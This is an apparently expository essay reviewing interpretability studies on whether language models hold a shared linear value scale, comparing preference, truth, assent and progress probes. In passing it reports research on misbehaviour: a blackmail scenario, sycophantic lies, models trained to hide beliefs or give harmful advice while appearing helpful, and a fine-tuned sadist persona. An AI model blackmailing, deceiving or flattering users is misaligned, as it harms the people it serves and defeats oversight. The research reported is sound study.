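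The correlation of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. Half the instructions express love and half express hate, so a score that captured only the direction of each change would also correlate strongly with the changes. If the love instructions raised the probability of choosing a task by 0.5 on average and the hate instructions lowered it by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group, that score's correlation would be 0.96.

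In a harder test, the researchers reran all the pairwise choices with the instructions in place and fitted new utilities, which correlated at only 0.11 with the model's usual ones. They then applied the original probe to activations from prompts that included the instruction. Its predictions correlated at 0.63 with the new utilities, and it ranked 66 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 77 per cent under normal conditions. A probe that scored each task by its content alone would be very unlikely to predict the new utilities this well.

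A second set of prompts gave the model opposing preferences about a task's subject and its type. For example, the model might be told that it loves cheese and finds maths tedious, then be given a maths problem about cheese. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The prompts did not specify which preference should take priority, so the probe could not have succeeded simply by detecting an instruction to pick or avoid the task.

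In the subtlest version, Gilg and colleagues changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography. That sentence said either that the character was fascinated by something, such as TED talks on AI, or that the character found it painfully dull. When they compared the two biographies, the matching task came first among 50 in the probe's ranking in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, where chance would give about one. In the other four it came second, behind a similar task. On Qwen it came first in 26 of 28.

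These experiments rule out a probe that responds only to the task. They do not quite rule out a probe that tracks a description of the text rather than a preference, because the prompt as a whole has changed. The probe can't be detecting mere mention of the subject, since a prompt about hating cheese mentions cheese as often as one about adoring it. But it could be detecting whether the prompt describes the task's subject warmly, which is a fact about the text that a good text encoder might also represent if given the instruction and the task together.

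### The evil persona

The comparison with the encoder therefore matters most where the probe and the encoder disagree. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They supplied a reply that complied with each request and read the probe at the end of the reply. They did this with the ordinary assistant and again after instructing Gemma to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and despises constructive work. The table shows the average score for the harmful versions minus the average for the benign ones.

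| Source of the probe's input | Ordinary assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With the ordinary assistant, both probes score the harmful version lower. Under the evil persona Gemma's probe reverses, as the persona's choices would lead us to expect, and the encoder's does not. This isn't because the encoder is unable to reverse. When the instructions told the model to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements did change places. (Gemma's probe also separates true statements from false ones, which raises a question of its own about what the direction represents.)

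The encoder's scores still moved in the same direction. Its gap between harmful and benign tasks shrank by about 69 per cent, so the text of the conversation alone accounts for a good part of the effect. A control persona called Aura, who believes she has an inner life and does not like harm, also narrowed the gap on Gemma but did not reverse it, so some of the narrowing may come from using any persona at all.

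The reversal also appears only on Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied reply. When the researchers read Gemma's probe at the end of the user's request, or used Qwen at either position, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. At the end of the user's request, the encoder separated harmful from benign better than the models' own activations did. The induced preferences for cheese and for the interests in the biographies are stronger evidence that the probe follows value, because those results held on both models.

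### A shared evaluator is a different matter

Gilg and colleagues devote half their study to whether different personas use the same representation of value, which is a separate question from whether different kinds of options share a scale. Switching persona changes the chooser but not the options, since every persona chose among the same tasks. Holding out a topic instead tests the probe on new kinds of options with the same persona. A network could have one rule for stories and another for maths, with every persona using both. A probe trained on one persona's stories would then work on another persona's stories but fail on maths for every persona.

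The comparison covered seven personas: the ordinary assistant, the evil one, Aura, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. Each had its own utilities and its own probe. In all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the test persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did. Transfer averaged about 0.44 and was rather lopsided. The contrarian's probe transferred best, although it was the worst at predicting its own persona's utilities. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, drawing them from four personas instead of one raised average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71, much as training on more families helps in the toy network.

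The most striking case is the evil persona, whose utilities correlate at −0.146 with the assistant's but at +0.243 with the predictions of the assistant's probe. Gilg and colleagues argue that a probe that merely reproduced the assistant's preferences could do no better than −0.146, so this one must have picked up something the personas share.

That limit holds only for a probe that perfectly copies the assistant's utilities. Suppose the assistant's utility for a task is its interest plus its harmlessness, and the evil persona's is its interest minus 1.5 times its harmlessness, where interest and harmlessness are independent and have equal variance. The two utilities then correlate at −0.20. A probe that reads only interest correlates with the assistant's utilities at 0.71 and with the evil persona's at 0.55. The second correlation is well above the supposed limit of −0.20, even though the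 probe gives each task the same score under both personas.

The true limit depends on how faithful the copy is. If a probe's scores correlate at a with the assistant's utilities, and the two personas' utilities correlate at c, the highest correlation the scores can have with the second persona's utilities is

ac + √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)).

With a = 0.867 and c = −0.146, the limit is 0.37, so an unchanging score could in principle reach the observed 0.243. To do so, the part of the score that departs from the assistant's utilities would have to correlate, by chance, at 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's utilities that the assistant's don't predict. But when a probe is applied to another persona's activations, its scores usually correlate less strongly than 0.867 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on. In the 30 pairs that did not involve the assistant, this correlation averaged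 0.674. If it is also 0.674 for the assistant's probe on the evil persona, the limit rises to 0.63 and the required chance correlation falls to 0.47.

In those same 30 pairs, the scores correlated at only 0.43 with the active persona's utilities. The probes' scores therefore matched the preferences they were trained on more closely than those of the active persona. A fairer benchmark is the probe's score for every task with no persona prompt. If scores taken under the evil persona don't predict its choices better than these fixed scores do, the probe isn't following the persona.

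The result for the evil persona is also less reliable. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in its utilities, and *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of −0.16 for the assistant's probe on the same persona. That experiment used different training tasks and read the activations at the start of the model's turn instead of the end of the user's, at a neighbouring layer. The sign of the most quoted result in this part of the study therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. The pattern across all 42 pairs is more robust, but it concerns personas created by instructions, and attempts to extend it to personas trained into a model's weights have had mixed results.

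### How different are the topics?

For a language model, maths and fiction tasks have more in common than food and money have for a hungry person. Both are written requests for text, made to a network that its developers trained to answer some requests willingly and decline others. Any feature that affects willingness in general can let a probe trained on one topic predict preferences in another.

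Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) identify several such features in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They gave 20 language models forced choices between tasks that the models then had to perform. The models avoided tedium and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help. They sought what the researchers call leisure, meaning tasks whose ideal answer is close to what the model writes when left to write freely. All three features can occur in requests about coding, history or diet. A probe for tedium alone would therefore rank tasks in an unseen topic quite well, even if the model had no scale that combined tedium with anything else.

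Tedium may be only a description of a task or part of how the network values it, depending on what the network does with it. If Gemma combines tedium with harm and interest into a total, that total is a shared scale and tedium is one of its ingredients. The deletion experiment suggests that whatever transfers lies mostly along one direction, which would be true of either a total or a single dominant ingredient. The opposing instructions about cheese and maths favour a total, because the probe's score followed the outcome when two considerations conflicted, and a measure of harmlessness or tedium alone would not have done so.

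Wang and colleagues' results also allow a stricter test. Their models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. Researchers could train a probe on tedious tasks, where the preference for short tasks is strongest, and test it on creative ones. The probe would predict the model's choices among creative tasks if it had found the model's valuation, but not if it had only learned to reward brevity.

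A better test would use families of options that differ in more than topic. Williams reviews a study by Ren and colleagues that asked models which of two past conversations, images or audio clips had made them happier. Linear probes on 12 open-weight models predicted these answers 82.9 per cent of the time, nearly matching the 84.6 per cent for utilities fitted directly to the answers. But the study never asked models to compare items from different media, so the utilities for a picture and for a conversation have no common zero or unit. Adding such comparisons would supply both. A probe trained on conversations and tested on pictures could not rely on the wording of a request, so to succeed it would have to use something common to the model's preferences about both.

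Williams regards the work of Gilg and colleagues as the strongest evidence so far that something close to a common currency guides a language model's choices, largely because adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations changes which task it picks. The results on held-out topics support a narrower claim about the kinds of things people ask of a chatbot. Most of the information that lets a probe rank unfamiliar requests of this kind lies along one direction in Gemma, and scores along that direction change when the model's preferences do. The results do not show that the same direction would rank a picture, an hour of computing time or the end of a conversation.

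## Do directions for value, truth and confidence turn out to be the same?

The direction that Gilg and colleagues fitted to Gemma's choices between tasks also separates true statements from false ones. They took short factual claims from CREAK, a public collection, and kept those that both models, Gemma and Qwen, judged correctly in all three attempts. Each claim appeared either as a sentence the user asked the model to say or as the model's own answer to a question. With 500 true and 500 false claims, the average probe scores for the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true claim and a random false one would score in the same order as the group averages 91 per cent of the time on Gemma and 82 per cent on Qwen.

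Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe generalises to a new type of preference. Saying a sentence on request is an option like any other, and an honest assistant would rather say true sentences, so a shared value scale should cover that preference too. But such broad transfer also casts some doubt on the results for unseen topics. A direction that responds to both attractive tasks and true sentences may measure the model's readiness to agree, or its confidence that it is doing well. Either could predict preferences in a new topic without being a value scale.

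### Three things a positive score could mean

Option value is how good an option is to the network. Progress is how well the network's current attempt at a task is going. Assent is whether the network endorses a statement. A shared scale in the sense used here has to carry option value, and these invented cases show how the other two can come apart from it:

| Situation | Option value | Progress | Assent |
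|---|---|---|---|
| A model works correctly through a tedious sum it would rather have skipped | Low | High | Accepts "the answer is right" |
| A model writes a comic poem it chose to write, but can't get it to rhyme | High | Low | Rejects "the poem rhymes" |
| A model checks a proof, a task it likes, and finds the mistake | High | High | Rejects "the proof is valid" |

Value, truth and confidence are probably correlated in ordinary use. When an assistant assigns a high value to a request, it will usually also accept it, assign a high probability to doing it well and begin its reply with an affirmative phrase. A direction fitted to one quantity will then predict the others too, unless researchers deliberately include cases where they diverge.

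### An axis for verdicts

Lu and colleagues found their axis by asking Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose each of 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", or to rate it from 0 to 9. For 134 of the statements, chosen to balance support and opposition, they recorded the activations at the last position before the answer and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdict.

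They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations. Depending on the multiple's sign, the model judged news headlines as more positive or more negative. It answered with A or B about the opinions and M or N about the headlines, so the direction can't just be making one letter more likely.

To test the link to truth, the researchers had the model judge 100 claims about the alphabet, of the form "'a' comes before 'b'", as right or wrong. They took the main direction of variation in that task as a truth axis. The claims' positions on that axis and on the opinion axis correlated at 0.995. A similar comparison with an axis for pleasant and unpleasant words gave 0.964.

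These figures compare the positions of particular items on two axes, not the angle between the axes. If the activations for true claims cluster around (5, 5) and those for false claims around (−5, −5), with an independent scatter of 0.35 in each entry, the first and second entries correlate at 0.995, although the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Any two directions that separate the clusters cleanly will give a figure close to 1. So the 0.995 shows that the opinion axis separates accepted claims from rejected ones, but not that the model uses a single direction for both purposes.

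Steering provides better evidence that one direction affects both opinions and facts. When Lu and colleagues steered the model away from the correct answer about the alphabetical order of two words, it usually produced a made-up reason for the wrong one. In one case it wrote that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". They found the same kind of effect in all eight models they tested, which came from four developers.

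This axis fits assent better than option value. Lu and colleagues built it from verdicts and read it just before the model gave one. In smaller models it matched the model's own answers more closely than the correct answers. The researchers call it a control signal for assent, and they expect it to have little influence on a question like 3 + 8, which doesn't call for a stance. They also compare it to the brain's common currency, because it puts judgements about what is good and what is true on the same scale. But a model can agree that people should pay their taxes without assigning a high value to the task of preparing a tax return.

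In one of their experiments, steering seems to do more than make the model readier to say yes. The model had to pick one of two words with no question attached. Steering strongly affected its choice when one word was positive and the other negative, such as "correct" and "incorrect" (slope 0.80), but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana" (slope 0.03).

This result rules out a direction that only promotes the word "yes", but it is not evidence that the axis encodes option value. Lu and colleagues added the same vector at every position in the text. If the axis held a value for each word on offer, this would have raised both values equally and left the choice unchanged. A tendency to give positive answers explains the result more simply, since "correct" is a positive answer and "apple" is not.

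The separation between true and false claims in CREAK is also weak evidence that Gemma values true sentences, because the text encoder can separate them too. We would still expect an honest assistant to value true sentences.

### What training on a maze brings out

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, looked for the traces that reward leaves in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and several other models to navigate a maze described in text, with an emoji on each square. Landing on a ruler earned a reward, landing on a card index brought a penalty, and landing on a receipt brought a very small penalty. The researchers chose emoji with no strong emotional associations, and got the same effects after swapping which ones earned rewards.

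The researchers computed a punishment vector by taking the average activation when a move led to a card index and subtracting the average for all other outcomes. They computed a reward vector the same way for moves that led to rulers. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. With only two kinds of outcome, they would have been exact opposites, because A − B is always the reverse of B − A, so the researchers also included moves that led to receipts, a neutral outcome. In reply to a reader of *How's it going?*, Han explained that the neutral activations form a triangle with the other two groups instead of lying on a line between them. The vectors remained nearly opposite when he compared rewarded moves with neutral ones alone.

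Adding the punishment vector during unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves more gloomily, become less confident in their factual answers and refuse more harmless requests. It also made them repeatedly correct themselves on maths problems. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors worked on models that had never seen the maze, and similar effects appeared in models that had only been pre-trained on text. Han and colleagues conclude that training on the maze used a direction that already existed. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples, so the effects do not depend on reward itself.

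The researchers interpret the direction as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. They call this functional welfare, which corresponds to progress, and they don't claim that the model experiences anything. The direction also distinguished correct from incorrect answers on maths problems and general-knowledge questions, even among answers the model gave with similar confidence, which supports their interpretation.

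Han and colleagues also liken their axis to a common currency, and Williams objects that they have not shown that the model uses it to compare options. A model in the maze can move north, south, east or west, but the researchers did not find a separate value for each move. They extracted the vectors when the model made a move that ended in reward or punishment. On the maths problems, they measured the axis just after telling the model that it was right or wrong. The axis could register outcomes in both tasks without the model using it to compare options.

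Williams considers a more generous interpretation, in which the model has only two options: continue with its current approach or try something else. The axis might then represent the value of continuing, and the model would backtrack when that value fell below some threshold. This would be a small decision-phase currency. But Han and colleagues observed backtracking on maths problems and not in the maze, where the model can't retrace its steps because squares become punishing once it has visited them.

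He also proposes a test for whether the model uses a shared value scale during learning. An untrained model would explore the maze with no written feedback, and after each move the experimenters would steer it along the axis, up for a ruler and down for a card index. If the direction works as an internal reward, the model should learn to seek rulers and keep seeking them for a while after the steering stops. Reversing the steering should then reverse the preference.

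The most relevant observation about option value is a remark Han made to the same reader. He doubted that the trained model "likes" the ruler emoji outside the maze, though he had not studied this rigorously. If he is right, the training connected the ruler to an axis for doing well without giving the model a general preference for rulers. A probe for progress would then respond strongly when the model reached a ruler in the maze, but would not show whether the model would choose one elsewhere.

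### Confidence in the current attempt

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) give the clearest demonstration that progress and option value can differ, in *The Value Axis*. They use "value" as in reinforcement learning, to mean the likely success of the current course of action. Like a reinforcement learning critic, their axis scores a situation, not the individual options in it.

The researchers built the axis from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player discovers the rule. In the first paragraph after that, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the words that satisfied the rule, and they took the average difference as the axis.

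On 25 rules not used to build it, the axis distinguished words after the rule was satisfied from words before, with a score above 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. This may not show transfer between rules, because a direction that tracked only position in the paragraph could pass the same test, whatever the rule.

The results on other tasks are more convincing. The researchers had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. The activations lay further along the axis for "yes" than for "no". When the researchers asked instead whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis tracks what the reply implies about success rather than agreement itself. The activations also moved down the axis just before the model began to correct itself. Steering the model up the axis made it backtrack less,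 and steering it down made it backtrack more.

Correct code solutions scored higher on the axis than damaged versions of the same solutions, by about one standard deviation when the researchers shuffled the lines and by less when they introduced subtle bugs. Position in the text can't easily explain this, because the two versions are about the same length.

Jiang and colleagues then gave the model a preference by training 50 copies of it to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21 per cent of trials before this training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2 per cent afterwards. When the researchers told the model to name its variables after its preferred word, it also wrote code with fewer comments, as it did when they steered it towards confidence.

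The rise appeared only when the word was in the model's own reply, not when it was among the options in the user's prompt. Raising an option's position on the axis within the prompt did not make the model pick it more often either. So although the rise resembles a shared scale taking in a new preference, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is. On this reading, when a trained model writes "grapefruit", the axis reflects its confidence that this was the right thing to do but does not help it decide to write the word.

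Differences between the models may partly explain that null result. Gilg and colleagues could steer Gemma's choices by changing the activations for the tasks on offer, but their method did not work on the larger Qwen model. However, the axis did change Qwen3-8B's confidence and backtracking, so the model was sensitive to it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis could help researchers measure a model's goals or preferences, but their own experiment counts against this for choices between options in a prompt.

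### Asking models what made them happier

The term "functional welfare" covers more than progress. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that Han and colleagues use it for a representation of how things are going relative to the model's goals, while Ren and colleagues use it for behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with moral status. Ren and colleagues' study therefore starts from what models report and do, and comes closer to measuring option value.

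In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues asked 56 models which past experiences had made them happier. For conversations, they inserted two transcripts into the prompt as if the model had taken part in them. Their probes, trained on twelve open-weight models, used the activations at the last position of each experience to predict its average utility and how much that utility varied. The probes predicted the answers almost as well as the fitted utilities did, with 82.9 per cent accuracy against 84.6 per cent.

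The small gap shows that nearly all the information in the fitted utilities can be read linearly, and Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferences are not merely a product of the output text. The gap does not show that all kinds of experience share one scale, because the models never compared text, images and audio with one another. Williams describes no probe trained on one of these media and tested on another.

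Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate how happy each experience had made them, from 1 to 7. These ratings correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.47 on average across 42 models, and agreed more closely in larger models. When models were given a tool for ending a conversation, they tended to use it more in conversations with low utility. In further work, the team optimised inputs to win the forced comparisons. According to the Center for AI Safety, these inputs also made the models rate themselves as happier and write in a more positive tone. The Center takes this as evidence that the measures reflect a common construct.

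They would also move together if the inputs prompted the model to play a cheerful character. Williams raises this possibility about the original question, which presupposes that the model can be happy. He explains the use of the exit tool differently. Developers train models to recognise inappropriate requests, and judging a request inappropriate could make a model both end the conversation and report that it was unpleasant. Ren and colleagues did not test whether steering along the probe's direction causes a model to end the conversation.

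Role-play is a particular concern because a direction for pleasantness may respond to a happy scene in a story that the model would rather not write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used stories about characters feeling 171 emotions to extract a direction for each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis among these directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The model used the same directions for the assistant, the user and fictional characters.

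Pleasantness also does not appear to determine what the model does. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, steering it towards either happiness or sadness made blackmail less common. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that models represent emotion concepts that influence their behaviour, but do not claim that models feel emotions as people do.

Williams mainly asks whether language models have functional equivalents of pleasant and unpleasant states. Whether they score options on one scale is a separate question, since a bored participant in an economics experiment can compare gambles without enjoying any of them. Some of Williams's objections therefore don't apply to option value, such as the lack of evidence that these states belong to the model itself or affect its judgement as moods do in animals. The relevant objections are that Han and colleagues found no values for individual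 options, and that Ren and colleagues did not test whether their direction influences choices.

A result from Jhaveri and colleagues suggests that a model can represent pleasantness long before its choices depend on it. In OLMo-2-32B, the directions for good and bad changed little during assistant training, but the model's choices barely depended on them until developers later trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same may have happened in Gemma, whose activations before assistant training already predicted the assistant's preferences fairly well.

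### Could progress or assent explain the transfer between topics?

Gilg and colleagues apply their probe to Gemma at the end of the user's message, before the model has attempted anything. The probe could still reflect progress, because a model may already have some expectation of success. Jiang and colleagues measured their axis just before Qwen3-8B began to answer real chatbot requests. Readings were highest for narrow tasks, such as extracting a figure from a passage, and lowest for open-ended or politically sensitive requests, including "is Taiwan China?". These differences were absent before the model's assistant training.

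An assistant might well prefer tasks it expects to complete. If expected success correlated with utility at 0.8 in every topic, a probe that read only expected success would also reach 0.8 on each unseen topic. That is not far below the 0.834 that Gilg and colleagues reported, so their figure can't exclude the possibility that their probe reads expected success instead of utility.

The cheese experiments make it less likely that the probe measures confidence. Telling Gemma that it hates cheese should not lower its confidence that it can solve a maths problem about cheese, yet the probe's score fell and the model became less likely to choose the problem. It is harder to rule out that the probe measures assent, because a model told that it hates cheese may also become less likely to agree to anything involving cheese.

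The probe's direction does not seem to depend much on the most obvious refusals, those of harmful requests. If readiness to comply were the whole explanation, harmful requests should strongly influence the probe, because assistants refuse them most often. Gilg and colleagues removed each of their five collections of tasks in turn and refitted the utilities and the probe. Without BailBench, the collection of harmful requests, the new direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Without Alpaca, which consists of everyday instructions, the cosine fell to 0.71. The comparison isn't quite fair, because BailBench supplied only about a tenth of the training tasks and Alpaca a quarter, and other collections may contain harmful requests too.

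A more precise test for assent would use only true statements. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Researchers could ask a model to choose between saying a welcome true sentence and an unwelcome one, and see whether the preference probe predicts the choice. Since the model accepts both sentences as true, a probe that measures only assent should do no better than chance.

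For progress, researchers could ask the model how likely it is to succeed at each task and check whether the probe still predicts utility among tasks with equal ratings. A partial correlation estimates this from the whole pool:

(r_pu − r_pc × r_uc) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_uc²))

Here r_pu is the correlation between probe scores and utilities, r_pc the correlation between probe scores and confidence, and r_uc the correlation between utilities and confidence. Suppose r_pu is 0.834. If r_pc is 0.7 and r_uc is 0.6, the partial correlation between probe scores and utilities, controlling for confidence, is 0.72, so confidence doesn't explain most of the probe's success. If r_pc is 0.95 and r_uc is 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.16, so the probe mostly tracks confidence rather than value.

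## What follows when a probe fails to transfer?

A failed transfer may mean that a network has no shared scale, or only that the probe missed it. Researchers have faced the same ambiguity with truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. An early transfer failure suggested that these probes had not found truth at all, but later work attributed much of the failure to the statements used for training and the layer probed.

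### How truth probes failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated an earlier held-out-family test on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes, which were small neural networks, on true and false statements about six subjects, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on a seventh. On scientific facts the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing.

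Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences. But the 550 statements made up only about 3 per cent of the training data, so a probe could misclassify them all and still fit nearly all of the data.

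Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by two directions. True and false statements lie on opposite sides along the first, whatever their wording. Along the second they also separate, but they swap sides when the statement contains a negation. In the following made-up network, the first entry of the activation is the general direction and the second is the one that depends on negation:

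| Statement | Activation | Score after training on affirmative statements | Score after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −0.6 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 0.6 | −1 |

The smallest-norm probe trained on affirmative statements has weights (0.2, 0.4). It relies mostly on the second entry, so it ranks negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement forces the weights to (1, 0).

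Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a similar geometry in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative facts correctly ranked 98.1 per cent of true–false pairs among new affirmative facts, but 7.9 per cent among negated ones. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415, compared with −0.6 in the made-up network. Adding the two directions gave a general direction that correctly ranked 95.4 per cent of negated pairs.

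That last figure does not prove that the model has a general representation of truth, because the sum of two separate directions would also work for both kinds. In an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepts that the general direction could be a combination of other features. His better evidence is that the direction also worked on material unlike the training statements. In scenarios where the model itself lied, his method was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for standard logistic regression.

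Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) provide even better evidence in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked nearly all the negated ones backwards. By the middle layers, a probe trained the same way ranked them correctly. At layer 7, the negation-dependent direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and the general one for 10 per cent, close to the four-to-one ratio in the made-up network. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share.

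So in this model the two-dimensional picture applies only to one stage of processing, and a researcher who probed only layer 7 would have wrongly concluded that the model never represents truth the same way for both kinds of statement. The choice of layer can't fully explain the failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of their model and still saw it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

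### Truth in new domains

Moving a truth probe to a new task has proved harder than moving it to negated statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes transferred among three collections of factual questions but generally failed on other tasks, and the paper concludes that truth directions are specific to tasks.

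Poulis and colleagues found a similar limit. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the activations contained information that the first probe didn't pick up. For longer arithmetic, the activations themselves separated true statements from false ones poorly. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts, but scored 0.96 on them when the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct. A value probe might likewise fail because nothing in the prompt led the model to evaluate the option.

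Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. Assistant training appears to have widened this gap. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth, excluding ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pre-trained versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe trained on all the domains together still detected the sycophantic lies, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them.

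### A sadist trained into the weights

Gilg and colleagues ran into the same problem when probing for value. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, about half of them written in the voice of a sadist. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task in 78 per cent of relevant choices and refused 4 per cent of the time, while its general abilities barely changed. They then fitted one probe to the default assistant and another to the sadist, and applied each probe to both personas.

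| Probe trained on | Correlation with the assistant's utilities | Correlation with the sadist's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuned sadist | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The options were the same tasks throughout, so this tests whether the probe transfers between choosers, not between kinds of options. It could have failed in much the same ways as a test between kinds of options.

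Gilg and colleagues think fine-tuning may have installed preferences that are at least partly distinct from the assistant's, which would mean new preference machinery. In a similar result on lie detection, Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that activation-based detectors worked on models instructed to lie but did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Training seems to make probes less reliable than prompting does, but neither experiment shows whether the training built a new representation or moved an old one.

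If it moved an old scale, the sadist's scale is a rotated version of the assistant's. Suppose the assistant stores a task's value as (v, 0) and the sadist stores it as (0, v). Each probe will work perfectly on its own model and give every task the same score on the other. Something similar happens within Gemma. Probes on its early layers already predict utilities at about 0.6, but they transfer poorly to the late layers, and the early and late directions are nearly perpendicular.

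Noisy utilities are a weaker explanation for the failed transfer. The sadist's utilities are harder to measure, partly because of remaining refusals, which may help explain why its own probe reaches a correlation of only 0.71. But the assistant's probe reached −0.10 on those same utilities, and the sadist's probe reached only 0.05 on the assistant's utilities, which are well measured. Sampling error is also too small to hide a substantial correlation, since with 1,207 tasks a correlation near zero varies by only about 0.03 by chance.

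The −0.10 result may also need to be compared with the score of a probe that merely reproduced the assistant's preferences. That score should be well below zero, because the sadist's preferences invert the assistant's topic by topic. If the two sets of utilities correlated at −0.5, for example, it would be around −0.47. A result of −0.10 would then mean that the probe's scores had moved some way towards the sadist's preferences, and that the correlation was near zero because this shift offset much of the inverse relationship between the two sets of preferences.

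Fine-tuning does not always break transfer. Gilg and colleagues also tested eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe from the ordinary assistant predicted every character's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. For a character trained to give harmful advice while appearing helpful, the correlation with the character's utilities was −0.14 for the assistant's utilities and 0.25 for the probe's predictions. These figures slightly overstate the probe's performance, because the researchers chose the best of five layers for each character. The seven prompted personas all ran on Gemma, so some of the contrast with the sadist may come from the model and not from how the sadist acquired its character.

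### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Comparing the probes' weights does not settle such questions, because probes with dissimilar weights can still transfer. Gilg and colleagues compared the weights of probes for their seven prompted personas and found an average cosine of only 0.09, with a maximum of 0.31. Those probes still transferred between personas, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

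Two probes with a cosine of zero can still produce identical scores. The simplest example is a network that stores the same number twice, so that an option of value v has the activation (v, v). The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both give that option a score of v. Real activations contain a great deal of this redundancy. Two probes can also differ along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and these differences have almost no effect on the scores.

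What matters is whether the scores agree on real inputs. For probes with weights w and u, the correlation between their scores is

wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw × uᵀΣu)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the activations. In the example all four entries of Σ are equal, and the formula gives 1. This is the weighted cosine that predicted transfer so well for Ying and colleagues, which is unsurprising once one sees that it measures how far two probes agree on the test data.

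Small cosines are also easy to misjudge. Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.014. An average of 0.09 is small but well above that. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* calls directions near-orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5, but in the earlier toy network, the food probe ranked money options perfectly at a cosine of 0.5. The paper also reports that probes forced to use few entries use almost entirely different ones for different tasks, but the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) also use different entries. The paper's failed transfers are therefore better evidence for task-specific truth than its geometry is.

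### Tests to run after a failure

Each explanation for a failed transfer predicts that a different repair will work:

| Why the probe failed | Repair that should restore transfer |
|---|---|
| It relied on features peculiar to its training families | Train on more families |
| The scale has a different zero, unit or sign in the new family | Refit only level and unit |
| The scale is nonlinear | Try a small nonlinear probe |
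| The same scale lies along a different direction | Realign the activations |
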